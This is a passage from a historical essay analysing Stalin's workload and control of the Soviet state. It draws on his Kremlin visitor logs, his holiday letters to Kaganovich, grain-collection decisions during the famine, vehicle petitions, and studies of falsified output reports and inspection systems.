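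| 1949 | 14.1% | 59.8% | 12.9% |

The groups overlap because some men, such as Voroshilov and Beria, belonged to more than one. Without Voroshilov, the military share falls to about 2 per cent in 1934 but is still 39 per cent in 1944. By then Aleksei Antonov of the General Staff was present for 45 per cent of Stalin's office hours, slightly more than Beria.

Much of the time the generals gained with Stalin had previously gone to other visitors. His office hours rose by only 8 per cent between 1939 and 1942, while the military share of participation rose by half and the government's fell by about a third. This fits the GKO's decision in February 1942 to divide the war economy among its members. Stalin did not add enough hours to supervise the economy as closely as before while also directing the army.

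Some senior officials seem never to have met Stalin in his office. *Records of persons Visited Stalin (1924-1953)* names several who never appear on the visitor lists, including Georgy Miterev, who ran the health commissariat from 1939 to 1947, and Semyon Ginzburg, who was in charge of military construction for most of the same period. Some party leaders in the republics and some commanders of military districts are also missing. These men could have met Stalin elsewhere, sent him papers, or had a Politburo member raise their business, but they had no recorded chance to make their case in the office where he met the heads of other commissariats.

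Historians disagree about what Stalin's visitors contributed. Wheatcroft argues that until the end of the war Stalin worked as the dominant member of a group, "Team-Stalin", and preferred small meetings he could control to large formal sessions. He cites Stalin's former secretary Bazhanov, who recalled that in the 1920s Stalin would let everyone speak and then propose the conclusion most of them were already moving towards. Wheatcroft adds that after Stalin's death his colleagues had a motive to describe him as a lone dictator, because if he had shut them out of decisions, they could not share the blame for what he did.

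Gregory and Harrison adopt the phrase "Team Stalin", but in their harsher account Stalin consulted his colleagues one at a time and treated them collectively as an instrument for carrying out his policy. The visitor lists cannot show whether this account is right, because an hour of argument and an hour of dictation have the same entry. They do make it hard to believe that Stalin worked out most decisions alone, at least before his last years. They also imply that when he settled a matter in his office, he had usually heard about it from people with an interest in the result.

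### Work outside the office

Even in 1942, Stalin spent most of his working time on reading, telephone calls, meetings at his dacha outside Moscow and other business that left no record like the log of visitors to his office.

Some omissions from the lists are easy to identify from other documents. Stalin first met the British minister Anthony Eden in March 1935 in Molotov's office, so the meeting is not on the lists. In January 1945 Stalin talked to a Yugoslav delegation for three and a quarter hours, and a record of the conversation survives, but the secretaries did not list the meeting. Pavel Sudoplatov, an intelligence officer, described several visits to the office in his memoirs, yet his name never appears. He may have used a pseudonym or misremembered.

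The lists can still test claims about particular days. They show that Stalin began receiving colleagues and commanders at 5:45 a.m. on 22 June 1941, the day Germany invaded, and held meetings every day up to 28 June. This contradicts an old story that he collapsed and saw nobody after the invasion. There are no entries for 29 and 30 June, so the story needs other evidence for those two days.

Stalin could evidently drive a campaign forward with very few meetings in his office, so a low number of hours does not mean that he had lost interest in a subject. *Cold Peace*, a review in Reviews in History of Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk's book on the years 1945 to 1953, summarises their finding that he kept control of the security agencies to the end by encouraging denunciations and unmasking plots. The last of these was the Doctors' Plot, a fabricated conspiracy among doctors who treated the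 leadership. Yet the security minister, Semyon Ignatiev, last saw Stalin in the office on 15 December 1952, eleven weeks before Stalin's final stroke.

### Withdrawal after 1945

In October 1945 Stalin took his first holiday since the war began, and in the following years he was usually away for three months or more. In 1950 he was away for nearly five months and received nobody at the Kremlin during that time. The secretaries recorded about 1,200 visits in 1947, 700 in 1950 and 500 in each of the next two years. In February 1953 he used the office on four days. On the last of them, 17 February, he gave half an hour to the Indian ambassador and an hour to an Indian peace campaigner, and then a quarter of an hour to Beria, Malenkov and Nikolai Bulganin, a deputy head of the government.

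His circle also narrowed. The shares of the eight most frequent visitors add up to the average number of them in the room at any time, which rose from 2.7 in 1939 to 5.9 in 1951. By 1951 Stalin mostly saw the same half-dozen men together. He was also seeing fewer outsiders, and he probably had fewer chances to hear one of the men contradict the others in private.

Historians give different reasons for the withdrawal. Wheatcroft stresses age and failing health. He says Stalin came to depend on Malenkov, Beria, Bulganin and the older leaders, resented this and began to make erratic decisions. He quotes the Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas, who found Stalin lively and quick-witted in 1945 but laughing at shallow jokes three years later. Gorlizki and Khlevniuk put less weight on senility or paranoia. According to Reviews in History, they see Stalin as a pragmatic ruler who kept politics for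 himself and left most economic administration to the Council of Ministers, the renamed Sovnarkom.

The second account explains more of the evidence. Declining health can explain Stalin's shorter hours, but not how the government kept working while he was away. The Council of Ministers had regular committees with wide powers over the economy, and its leaders included younger men with technical training as well as Malenkov, Beria, Mikoyan and Kaganovich. When Stalin was out of Moscow, its inner bureau often acted as what Gorlizki and Khlevniuk call a "genuinely collective agency". Its members debated questions fully and sent commissions to establish the facts. Stalin's deputies thus had the authority and the organisation to settle economic business without him, which is the best reason to think that many of the 3,200 Politburo items of 1951 were not his personal decisions.

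Stalin could take any of this power back, as he did in 1947 when he initiated a currency reform. He also spent effort on matters that a ruler short of time might have left alone. In 1946 the party attacked two literary journals, the poet Anna Akhmatova and the satirist Mikhail Zoshchenko. Gorlizki and Khlevniuk show from the record of an Orgburo meeting that Stalin was the most aggressive speaker, and that Zhdanov, whom historians long regarded as the author of the campaign, was unusually quiet. Stalin therefore chose what to keep for himself by his own sense of what threatened his power or the country's standing, not by how many people a decision would affect.

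Stalin was also careful not to let any one man replace him. Before the war he had left Kaganovich or Molotov in charge during his holidays. In November 1952 the party leadership ruled that Malenkov, Khrushchev and Bulganin would take turns chairing its meetings in his absence, and that Beria and two others would do the same for the government. *Records of persons Visited Stalin (1924-1953)* interprets this as insurance against a seizure of power. The arrangement was adequate for day-to-day business, but it gave none of the deputies the standing to change a policy Stalin had fixed.

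Two such policies concerned agriculture and the Gulag, the system of forced-labour camps. Beria and Malenkov both knew that the existing approach was failing and, by Gorlizki and Khlevniuk's account, were already working on plans for reform. They did not press these plans because they understood that raising them with Stalin would be useless and dangerous. As Reviews in History points out, this is hard to reconcile with the book's wider argument that the leaders were not divided over policy. Because the two men kept their plans to themselves, they would have appeared to have none.

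Nobody had raised these questions, so they added nothing to Stalin's decision load and would not have appeared in any backlog of papers. More time in the office would have helped only if a colleague had been willing to use it to tell him that his policy was wrong. On 27 March 1953, three weeks after his death, the new leaders announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. Most of these leaders had already been running the government in his absence, and they needed no new staff or information to issue the amnesty.

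## Letters and telegrams: what Stalin decided while on holiday

From 1931 to 1936 Stalin spent two to three months a year by the Black Sea and directed the Politburo from there by letter and cipher telegram. He wrote down what he could have said aloud in Moscow, so the messages usually show both the subject and what he wanted done about it. They are especially useful because officials almost never recorded the Politburo's disagreements, as Davies notes in an essay on Soviet economic policy.

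Most of the letters went to Kaganovich. *The Stalin-Kaganovich Correspondence, 1931-36* (Davies, Khlevniuk, Rees and colleagues, 2003) describes Kaganovich's position as in effect the second most important in the Central Committee, although no formal decision created it. He consulted Stalin about every Politburo decision of any significance. *Des lettres comme action* (Cohen, 1997) interprets eighty of Stalin's letters from Kaganovich's papers as Stalin's way of acting while he rested.

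Stalin could answer a telegram the same day. A Presidential Library list includes one from Kaganovich on 20 September 1933 about working with France on aircraft, and Stalin's reply of that date. Letters took longer. Stalin's proposal to end bread rationing, dated 22 October 1934, apparently reached Kaganovich on the 28th, and the Politburo agreed to it at once. Colleagues also sent him decisions the Politburo had already taken, and Gregory notes in *The Dictator's Orders* that Stalin's refusal effectively killed a decision.

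### Counting the letters

Davies, Ilič and Khlevniuk, in the volume edited by Rees, analysed 349 letters and telegrams that Stalin sent to Kaganovich and other colleagues during the six holidays. They counted 654 mentions of an issue, of which 39.9 per cent concerned domestic policy, 32.7 per cent the economy, and 27.4 per cent foreign policy and trade.

| Year | Days covered | Letters and telegrams | Mentions | Mentions per day | Agriculture | Foreign policy |
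|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 46 | 50 | 127 | 2.8 | 11% | 7% |
| 1932 | 81 | 91 | 191 | 2.4 | 19% | 17% |
| 1933 | 76 | 61 | 108 | 1.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 1934 | 80 | 55 | 85 | 1.1 | 20% | 22% |
| 1935 | 76 | 58 | 97 | 1.3 | 14% | 27% |
| 1936 | 63 | 34 | 46 | 0.7 | 17% | 28% |

The dates in the study cover 422 days, so Stalin mentioned about 1.5 issues a day. By Rees's count, the Politburo recorded about ten items a day between 1931 and 1934, while Siegelbaum's average for the whole decade works out to about eight. At ten items a day, Stalin made one written mention for every six or seven Politburo items.

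That ratio is only a rough guide, because mentions don't correspond one-to-one with Politburo items. On 2 September 1936, for example, Kaganovich telegraphed Stalin the plan for the last quarter of the year and asked for his opinion. The plan set targets for industrial output, rail freight, investment, grain, sugar and vodka, and Stalin could have approved them all with one word. He could also return to one dispute in several letters, or complain about a newspaper article that had never been Politburo business.

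The letters also omit some of his decisions. Historians have no record of what he settled by telephone, and he sometimes postponed a question until he returned. For instance, he opposed importing some steel pipes and asked Kaganovich to delay the matter until the autumn if possible. Even if including these matters tripled the number of issues he dealt with, the total would be less than half the number of Politburo items.

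The daily rate fell by about three-quarters between 1931 and 1936. Part of the fall is explained by the economic crisis of 1932, since mentions of the economy dropped from 73 in 1932 to 8 in 1936. Stalin may also have used the telephone more or left more to his deputies, but the letters alone are not enough to tell which.

### Where his attention went

Foreign policy accounted for the most mentions, at 18.8 per cent. Agriculture had 16.1 per cent, and internal politics, mainly appointments and the organisation of party and government, had 15.7 per cent. Industry had 5.7 per cent. Finance, labour and planning together had 21 mentions over six holidays, or about 3 per cent.

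The amount of diplomacy in the letters surprised historians. Jonathan Haslam, a leading specialist, had concluded from the documents available before the archives opened that Stalin rarely managed day-to-day diplomacy directly. The letters show him deciding both large and small diplomatic questions. Japan, which invaded Manchuria in 1931, came up 34 times, twice as often as Germany. In October 1933 Kaganovich and Molotov sent him the foreign commissar's instructions for a conversation with President Roosevelt, and the Presidential Library lists Stalin's handwritten reply.

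The time of year affected what he wrote about. Most of the holidays fell between August and October, when the state was collecting grain, and by then the leaders had often settled the outline of the next year's plan. In July 1935 a meeting in Stalin's office and a Politburo session a week later raised planned investment for 1936 from 17.7 to 27.3 billion roubles. He left on holiday about two weeks after that. So the shortage of letters about planning is poor evidence that he neglected it all year.

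Stalin's neglect of finance is harder to explain by the timing of his holidays. Serious financial problems arose in August and September 1934, while he was away, but Davies, Ilič and Khlevniuk found no sign in his correspondence that he kept up with these problems.

Counting mentions also hides how much effort Stalin put into a subject. At 4:05 a.m. on 6 September 1936, he sent a long telegram from the resort of Sochi about the party newspaper Pravda. In Stalin (1936), *Stalin to Kaganovich and Molotov*, he complained that the paper had "reduced everything to the personal element" in its articles on the recent trial of Zinoviev, Kamenev and other former oppositionists. He then set out, point by point, what the articles should have said, including that an attack on him and the other leaders was an attack on collective farming and industrialisation, and so an attempt to restore capitalism.

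The telegram does not mention a proposal from Moscow, so Stalin probably raised the subject himself. The study counts only one mention of the press in 1936, presumably this one. That mention has the same weight in the percentages as a one-line approval.

### Grain reports and the famine

About half of Stalin's mentions of the economy concerned agriculture. He was most interested in grain collections, the compulsory deliveries that farms made to the state. On holiday he received collection figures every five days, often three or four reports at a time. In 1933, 15 of the 17 telegrams sent to him in one top-secret series were grain reports. He received monthly figures for industrial output five times during his 1933 holiday, twice each in 1934 and 1935, and not at all in 1936.

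Yet the lists of papers he received on holiday contain no statistics on the size of the harvest, even in 1936, when it was poor. Davies, Ilič and Khlevniuk write that he studied economic statistics with "tunnel vision". This mattered because collection reports showed how much grain the state had taken but not how much remained. Low deliveries could mean that peasants were hiding grain or that they had none.

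In the summer of 1932, as the crisis deepened, Stalin turned to reorganisation and punishment. On 17 July he proposed moving the state farms from the agriculture commissariat to a new one. On 5 August he wrote that the main shortcoming of the leadership in agriculture was organisational. He initiated the decree of 7 August, which punished theft of collective-farm property with death or at least ten years' imprisonment. Some Politburo members expressed doubts about the decree, and he overrode them.

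Stalin also helped to settle the official figure for that year's harvest. In a letter of 12 September 1933, which Gregory quotes in *The Dictator's Orders*, he agreed with Molotov that the grain figure for 1932 "must be 698 million centners—not less". The translation calls this "collections", but it must mean the whole harvest, because it equals 69.8 million tons, almost four times the starting plan for collections from collective farms and individual peasants. The wording suggests that the leaders were agreeing on a number to use rather than learning the result of a measurement.

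Changes to the grain collection targets needed Stalin's approval. In August 1931 Kaganovich told him that the Politburo had put off a question about grain until the 20th to get his opinion. Between August 1932 and February 1933 the Politburo reduced the plan for collective farms and individual peasants from 18.1 to 14.9 million tons. Stalin approved each cut, and he later approved the small allocations of food and seed.

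Regional and district officials who could see the hunger around them pressed for the cuts. In two Ukrainian regions alone, fifty district party committees opposed their targets as unrealistic, according to a letter Stalin wrote on 11 August 1932, cited by Davies, Ilič and Khlevniuk. Ukraine's grain plan eventually fell from 5.8 to 3.8 million tons, but the state still took enough grain to cause famine in the spring of 1933.

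Gregory and Harrison report that the head of the Ukrainian party, unlike other regional leaders, did not fight for lower targets, and that millions of people starved as a result. This overstates the effect of his inaction, since Ukraine received about 2 million of the 3.2 million tons of reductions. But relief depended on officials asking for it and on Stalin believing them.

Stalin treated regions differently. In 1931–32 he feared that his native Georgia was "on the verge of hunger" and ordered Mikoyan to send grain to the west of the republic and personally oversee its delivery. Gregory (2003), in *Bergson's Basic Hypothesis and the Soviet Archives*, contrasts this with other regions, where Stalin made "feigning hunger" a counter-revolutionary offence.

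### What he confirmed, changed and started

Stalin left no written comment on most Politburo business during his holidays, so probably either his deputies settled it themselves or he let their drafts stand. Davies, Ilič and Khlevniuk write that he often supported or criticised colleagues' proposals on the matters he did take up, but they do not count how often he did each.

Kaganovich's account of 30 and 31 August 1931 shows how much the deputies handled. On the first day the Politburo discussed foreign trade, oil transport, and state purchases of vegetables and meat, and decided to buy an oil tanker. On the second, Kaganovich dealt with a shortage of railway sleepers, set up a commission to schedule grain shipments to the ports from 34 regions, and arranged to move tractors from agriculture to the timber industry. Of these steps, Gregory's summary marks only the tractor transfer as needing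 Stalin's approval. Kaganovich reported only what he thought important enough for Stalin to know, so his full workload was larger.

Stalin could also find it hard to change a decision from a distance. On 17 June 1932 the Politburo raised investment for July to September by 250 million roubles, 150 million of it for heavy industry. Stalin complained in a letter that the heavy industry commissariat was "drowning in money", and wrote again a week later about the dangers of the increase. On 29 June he agreed to leave the plan alone because the Politburo had already approved it.

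The finance commissar, Grigory Grinko, then proposed cutting investment by 1.5 billion roubles. Molotov and Kaganovich preferred a smaller cut, and on 17 July Kaganovich sent the request to Stalin, who replied three days later that the cut must be at least 500 to 700 million. The Politburo approved 700 million despite protests from Ordzhonikidze, who ran heavy industry. Stalin's approval was decisive, but for a month he had wanted lower investment, and he got it only after Grinko reopened the question.

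The end of bread rationing counts as a matter Stalin started, because his letter of October 1934 put it on the agenda. But he drew on the analysis of officials whom the letter did not mention. In July, Grinko and the head of the State Bank had warned him and Molotov that the state was issuing more currency than planned, and had proposed selling more goods at higher prices. These measures made it easier to abolish the cheap bread ration.

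A case from August 1934 shows how much Stalin's intervention could change an outcome. Nakhaev, an officer in a civil defence society, led unarmed trainees into a Moscow barracks, called for a new revolution and told them to seize the weapons in the guardhouse, but nobody obeyed. Kaganovich reported the incident with restraint and passed on Voroshilov's view that Nakhaev was a "psychopath". Nakhaev had been carrying poison and apparently planned to kill himself.

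Stalin decided what the investigation of Nakhaev should find before the police had evidence for it. After reading the first vague interrogation records, he insisted that Nakhaev confess to belonging to an organisation and to being a foreign spy, "Polish-German or Japanese". With some effort, the police produced a link to a former tsarist general, who supposedly had contacts at the Estonian mission. In December the Politburo sent the case to a secret military tribunal, and Nakhaev was probably executed.

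By contrast, Stalin seems to have played no part in the first weeks of the Stakhanov productivity campaign, which began while he was on holiday in 1935. The only reference to it in his correspondence with Kaganovich is a paragraph about train drivers who had increased their speeds, in Kaganovich's telegram of 5 September. Stalin apparently did not respond. Ordzhonikidze, the campaign's main sponsor, sent him two letters that month, both about tests of an artillery gun.

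Ordzhonikidze may have telephoned Stalin, though historians have found no trace of a call. He also had good reason to expect Stalin's approval, because in May Stalin had told Red Army graduates that people who mastered new technology could work "miracles". Subordinates could therefore start something large by guessing what Stalin wanted, without asking him to decide. Once the campaign had proved popular, Stalin praised it in a speech on 17 November.

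### The dictator's curse

Gregory attributes the dictator's curse to officials' expectations about blame. A deputy gained little from making a good decision alone, but he was responsible if Stalin disliked the result. Asking Stalin first took only a telegram and perhaps a few days, and it made him share the responsibility.

Stalin received trivial and important questions in similar form. According to Gregory, almost every message from Kaganovich set out options and asked for Stalin's opinion. By answering small questions, Stalin confirmed that his deputies had been right to ask, and even when he refused to answer, they still had to worry that he would object later.

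On 12 September 1933, for example, Stalin wrote to Molotov to agree the next year's investment ceiling and the harvest figure for 1932. But the next day he refused to read drafts on educational establishments, complained that the paperwork was "piling up to my chest" and told his colleagues, "Decide yourself and decide soon!"

A few weeks later he rebuked the Politburo for not distributing tractors exactly as he had proposed. "I insist on my opinion!" he told Kaganovich. The two messages were consistent to Stalin, who cared about tractors and did not want to read about schools. But he had given his deputies no reliable way to tell which subjects they could settle alone. They had good reason to fear a mistake, since that same autumn he accused Ordzhonikidze, Kaganovich and Molotov of supporting "reactionary elements in the party".

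Fear of blame does not explain the whole pattern. Stalin's colleagues became more cautious after 1932, and by 1936 the arrest of industrial managers had made it still more dangerous to act independently. If fear alone made colleagues refer decisions to him, he should have written about more issues, but he mentioned far fewer. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the study counts what Stalin wrote and not what others asked him. Counting the questions he received, including those he ignored, would be a better test.

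Ordzhonikidze also doesn't fit the theory well. He ran heavy industry with considerable freedom and helped launch the national Stakhanov campaign without waiting for Stalin. Evidently, an official with a strong position and clear responsibilities could decide a good deal. The curse would have been worse where responsibility was unclear or Stalin had already shown an interest.

Gregory and Harrison offer a second explanation, Stalin's refusal to be bound by rules. Officials could have applied a fixed formula for sharing out tractors without asking him, but he would have lost the freedom to favour a region or change his mind. Officials below him who handed out scarce goods would have lost the same freedom. As Gregory puts it, the rule would then have become the dictator. The leaders kept their discretion, but as a result they had to deal with constant requests for decisions and frequent revisions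 to plans. The resolution of April 1931 fits this explanation, since it delegated work without limiting Stalin's right to overrule the result.

In other cases Stalin wanted decisions referred to him. He followed the grain collections every five days and expected to approve changes to the targets. He asked for the steel-pipe decision to wait for his return. When Ordzhonikidze disputed another decision, Stalin proposed a special Politburo meeting that both of them would have to attend. He had chosen to keep this part of his workload, so calling it a curse would be misleading.

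Stalin's wish for control best explains why major questions about grain, investment and foreign policy reached him. His refusal to accept rules better explains why small questions did too, since his deputies could not be sure which matters they could safely settle themselves. Fear of blame made them ask when in doubt. The sources do not show how many referrals each cause produced, and a single telegram could easily have had all three.

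### Small matters as a method of control

Stalin also chose to intervene in small matters that others could have handled. Gregory's examples from Stalin's correspondence include the number of lanes on a bridge, the depth of a canal, a Ford car for an official and the new name of a Moscow square. Some of these appear in the same letters as orders to dismiss a commissar or shoot officials. Gregory takes this as evidence that Stalin could not easily tell important questions from trivial ones.

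Davies, Ilič and Khlevniuk suggest that these interventions also helped Stalin rule, and compare him with political and business leaders elsewhere. Officials never knew which question would interest him, and they could lose their jobs or their freedom if one did. They therefore had to treat any matter as one he might examine.

The ratio of 1.5 mentions to ten Politburo items understates Stalin's power, because he could influence far more decisions than he read. Similarly, a tax office that checks one return in fifty can make all fifty taxpayers more careful if the penalty for cheating is high.

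But unlike taxpayers, Stalin's officials often did not know what he was checking for, and a factory manager with an impossible target could not avoid trouble by obeying. Such officials could protect themselves by asking Stalin first, which added to his workload, or by hiding the problem. So even if unpredictable checks made officials pay attention to Stalin, they might still not tell him the truth.

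Davies, Ilič and Khlevniuk conclude that Stalin's interventions kept the state apparatus under pressure and created "the illusion" that all of it was under control. They base this judgement on the letters, and nobody has measured how many orders officials carried out because they feared his attention. The grain collections and the Nakhaev case show that he did have control in some areas. He had much less control over the daily work of farms and factories, which he seldom saw.

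Stalin himself did not fully believe the illusion. Gregory quotes his fears that directives would remain on paper and that a Politburo decision would get "bogged down in the bowels" of the bureaucracy. He wished in vain for a special commission to force officials to carry out orders.

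## Case files: what Soviet officials withheld, changed and invented

Stalin had reason to fear that even the state's main economic orders would remain on paper. The law required enterprises to fulfil their plans, but ministries hardly ever finalised one. According to Gregory and Harrison, searches of the ministry archives have found only one final annual plan, for light industry in 1939. Every other plan was labelled "draft" or "preliminary".

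A draft plan worked as an informal agreement that almost any superior could change. An enterprise usually received a few output targets when the plan period was half over. Officials worked out its cost and productivity targets afterwards, for reporting. Some large enterprises near Moscow told Gosplan's representatives that they had not seen an annual plan for years.

Superiors at every level gained from leaving plans open, since they could move resources at short notice and reward people whose support they wanted. In early 1933, for example, the Politburo overturned a vehicle distribution plan that its own transport committee had approved. It tripled the Kazakhstan party committee's share and reserved 90 per cent of the vehicles for bodies that supervised agricultural producers. Lack of time at the top does not explain the constant revision well, because revising plans took more time than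 settling one would have.

At a meeting in December 1946, the industrial ministers complained about how often their plans changed. The electronics minister said that his ministry's plan changed many times within a single quarter or even a month, and that the ministry usually worked from supplementary decrees instead. The aviation minister thought it "better to have one plan than to change it twenty times". Ordzhonikidze had complained similarly in the 1930s about the decrees he received every day. Ministers wanted less interference, so they had reason to exaggerate, but the archives also contain thousands of revisions, including orders for one factory to make up another's shortfall immediately.

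### How ministries protected themselves

Ministries that expected their plans to change had little reason to put much work or information into them. Many sent in their proposals at the last minute to avoid doing the work twice. They also left out detail, and in April 1933 Gosplan complained that their plans were too incomplete to use. Ministries refused figures to Gosplan and the finance officials on grounds of national security, an excuse that was hard to challenge because the state's secrecy rules were themselves secret. In 1935 warship builders ignored orders from the highest state authority, arguing that the orders interfered with military work.

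Vague plans gave ministries power, because they could decide whatever the plan left out. Even investment, which the Politburo watched closely, was planned vaguely. The Politburo gave ministries and regions a sum of roubles to invest, and Gregory and Harrison find that nobody seemed to know how much construction and machinery the money bought.

The ministries' habit of offering Gosplan easy targets while setting harder ones for their own enterprises spread to their departments. *Creating Soviet Industry* (Gregory and Markevich 2002) quotes the commissar for light industry, who complained in March 1933 that his own departments were giving factories higher targets than his board had approved. He warned that this would lead to overspending.

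Suppose, for example, that a ministry promises Gosplan 100 tractors and asks its tractor department for 105, and the department asks the factories for 110. If the factories build 103, both they and the department have missed their targets, but the ministry can report beating the plan by 3 per cent. The ministry is safe, and Stalin has not learned how many tractors the factories could have built.

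Ministers' own staff hid information from them in the same way. At a meeting of the heavy industry commissariat in the mid-1930s, an official named Tal described passing round a short survey that asked managers when they could do without subsidies and what profit they would then make. The first two men passed the form on blank, and another wrote only "1936". Ordzhonikidze, who headed the commissariat, predicted that managers would now refuse to answer because they feared he would use the results against them.

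The leadership's main remedy was to split large commissariats into smaller ones. A smaller commissariat presumably had less room to hide reserves, but splitting also created more commissariats whose disputes the centre had to settle.

### Gosplan as a truthful reporter

Stalin's other remedy was Gosplan, which had no production results of its own to defend. Its leaders could keep his trust even if the economy did badly, as long as they reported on it honestly. If Gosplan had also decided who got which materials, it would have had failures to hide.

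Gosplan had only fifty specialists in 1925. In 1929 Stalin made clear he did not want "balances" and "limits" that restricted his freedom, and a purge of Gosplan's staff followed. That year, one planning official said specialists were admitting in the corridors that they would rather stand up for high growth rates than sit in jail for low ones.

After the purge Gosplan protected itself by doing as little as possible. In the early 1930s its most comprehensive balances covered only thirty raw materials, eight energy sources and four types of machinery. It refused to specify which products each customer should receive because, it said, it was "not a supply organization". It became more active only in the late 1940s, under Voznesensky.

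Gosplan was therefore better placed to tell Stalin whether ministries had met their targets than whether the targets made sense, since its staff had learned in 1929 that honesty about targets could be dangerous. Even its reports on results depended partly on figures from the ministries. Stalin gave overlapping duties to other agencies, including the economic department of the NKVD, the political police. If two agencies disagreed, he would at least know that something was wrong, though finding out which was right took time.

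### Requests for cars and lorries

The government's files on vehicles show what happened to information that officials did send to the top. Vehicles were scarce, and Molotov, the head of government, and his two deputies decided who got them. Most went by quarterly plan to about two dozen ministries and regional authorities, but anyone could also write to the government, or to Molotov personally, to ask for one. *Commissars and cars* (Lazarev and Gregory, 2003) analysed 557 such petitions from 1933, 92 per cent of that year's surviving civilian requests.

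Lazarev and Gregory tested two explanations of how the commission chose who got vehicles. If it was trying to raise output, it should have favoured petitioners who could make good economic use of a vehicle, and if it was buying loyalty, people whose support mattered, whatever their economic case. They recorded the features of each petition and used regression to estimate how each one affected the number of vehicles granted, allowing for the others.

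| Feature of the petition | Expected if the aim was output | Expected if the aim was loyalty | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic argument | Helps | None | Hurts, on weaker evidence |
| Right or ability to buy | Helps | None | Hurts |
| Support from planners | Helps strongly | None | None clear |
| Support from a top leader | Helps | Helps strongly | Helps strongly |
| Famous petitioner | None | Helps strongly | Helps strongly |
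| Signed with a personal name | Hurts | Helps | Helps strongly |
| Based in Moscow | Hurts | Helps | Helps |

Explicit promises of loyalty also reduced a petitioner's chances. Lazarev and Gregory suggest that such promises were not credible or marked the writer as an outsider.

The commission's office routine made it hard for an economic argument to succeed. A transport adviser named Gorbachev, probably no relation of the later Soviet leader, processed most of the petitions with the help of two secretaries. He underlined the petitioner's name, the number of vehicles and sometimes their purpose, then sorted the petitions into categories. Most of the petitioners' calculations never reached the three men who decided. Molotov reviewed about 50 of the orders and read them much more carefully, but he could not keep track of the distribution of even this one product. There is no sign that the commission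 ever asked petitioners how many vehicles they already had.

Contacts in Moscow could make up for a poor first result. Young Communists from Poltava, in Ukraine, spent two weeks in the capital and met one of Molotov's deputies, but got nothing. The Moscow-based news agency TASS also failed at first. A month later its director wrote that vehicles were now available and that he needed a new resolution, and the commission agreed.

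The study is good evidence that economic information had little influence, but its statistical models were much less successful at predicting individual outcomes. The commission gave nothing to 381 of the 557 petitioners, so guessing that every petition would fail would have been right 68 per cent of the time. The models were right 67.5 to 72.5 per cent of the time. They explained refusals better than successes, and Lazarev and Gregory compare the process to a lottery that only some petitioners could enter.

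The petitions also cannot show whether the petitioners told the truth, or how Stalin himself would have decided. Lazarev and Gregory infer that the same political bias affected the quarterly plans, which distributed most of the vehicles, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. Agriculture and the food industry received 45 per cent of the vehicles in the plans but 12 per cent of those granted by petition, while the party received about 1 per cent in the plans and 12.5 per cent by petition. Agriculture's large share made economic sense, because collectivisation had drastically reduced the number of horses.

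Officials also changed decisions on vehicles after the centre had made them. *The wheels of a command economy* (Lazarev and Gregory, 2002) describes wholesalers who ignored their instructions and kept vehicles for themselves or redirected them to others. The centre, which had already discarded information sent up to it, therefore also lost control of some of the vehicles it allocated.

### Managers who reported goods they had not made

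A manager who missed his target could report that he had met it. Soviet officials called the fictional output *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Before the archives opened, émigrés who had worked in the Soviet economy told researchers that small deceptions were common but large ones were dangerous and rare. *Forging Success* (Harrison 2009) uses court and party records to examine cases where the authorities had caught someone.

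Some of the cases come from trials that followed a secret government decree of July 1946 against *pripiski*. The others come from the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members.

| | Trials, 1946–47 | Party investigations, 1943–62 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 59 | 88 |
| Average number of offenders | 3 | 5 |
| Average shortfall hidden, as a share of the plan | 25% | 22% |
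| Average public loss, roubles | almost 125,000 | nearly 1.7 million |
| Average private gain, roubles | nearly 80,000 | more than 170,000 |

These were large sums, since the average monthly wage was about 570 roubles in 1946 and 1,000 in 1961. Some frauds were therefore far bigger than the émigrés' accounts suggest.

One investigation concerned a tank factory in Cheliabinsk, in the Urals. On 31 August 1943 the factory told Moscow that it had completed its August plan, but it did not finish the work until 15 September. By the end of September it still had 44 per cent of that month's plan to complete. The regional party secretary knew about the shortfall and told the director to make it up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3 per cent of the September plan, though it did not complete that plan until 15 October.

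On 6 October the minister for the tank industry congratulated the director on third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew they had not earned it and began to grumble, which probably led to the scheme's exposure. Moscow had received prompt and precise monthly reports with false figures.

A fraud like this needed accomplices. A customer that depended on the missing goods would notice at once, so the manager had to persuade it to keep quiet, perhaps by promising to deliver later. Regional officials also wanted a record of fulfilled plans, and often helped. Other managers relied on hidden reserves. In 1952 a textile factory near Vladimir met its plan with equipment the planners did not know about. In 1953 the commandant of a forced-labour brick factory counted more than a third of a million bricks nobody had graded or certified.

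Harrison could study only frauds that somebody exposed and officials recorded. The fifth of the population living nearest Moscow accounted for more than half of the party investigations but less than a tenth of the trials. This difference probably reflects where each authority looked more than where managers lied. The cases show how fraud worked and how large it could become, but not what share of all Soviet reports was false.

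The number of trials is also a poor guide because officials often protected managers who broke rules. They did so partly because a loyal manager might have to break rules to get the work done. Courts held only 160 trials under the 1946 decree against false reports between October 1946 and June 1947, while in 1948 they jailed more than 300,000 people under a law against theft of state property. Higher officials who knew about a fraud seldom stood trial beside the manager. Moscow had ordered every republic to report monthly on how it was enforcing the decree, but only nine did.

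The party investigations peaked in 1960, under Khrushchev. His campaign to match American meat consumption led provinces to count the same deliveries more than once. Chinese officials had exaggerated harvests in a similar way two years earlier. Large-scale false reporting could therefore happen without fear of Stalin.

### Inspectors, and the problem of whom to blame

More inspectors might have found more fraud, but Stalin did not want an unlimited number of them. Markevich (2007), in *How Much Control is Enough?*, used historical records to study the size and organisation of Stalin's control system. He found that Stalin behaved as if he were trying to make the system as efficient as possible within two limits: inspectors might be disloyal, and too many centres of power could create a "chaos of orders".

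The second danger arose because Stalin let inspectors intervene in the work they were checking, since his orders could not cover every circumstance. A factory could then receive one instruction from its ministry and another from an inspector. Several times he limited the size of the control system and encouraged people to report wrongdoing, which cost less than employing inspectors. But his doubts about the inspectors' loyalty also led him to set up more agencies.

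This evidence concerns Stalin's choices and does not measure how much distortion his inspectors prevented. A control system could be the best available for its cost and still miss most false reports. The claim that he was efficient is also hard to test without knowing what additional inspectors would have found.

When inspectors did find a failure, the ruler still had to decide whose fault it was. Markevich, in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, models this as a game. An order can fail because the subordinate did not try or because the order was impossible to carry out, and only the subordinate knows which. The ruler can punish the subordinate, help him by correcting the order and providing more resources, do both, or give up the project.

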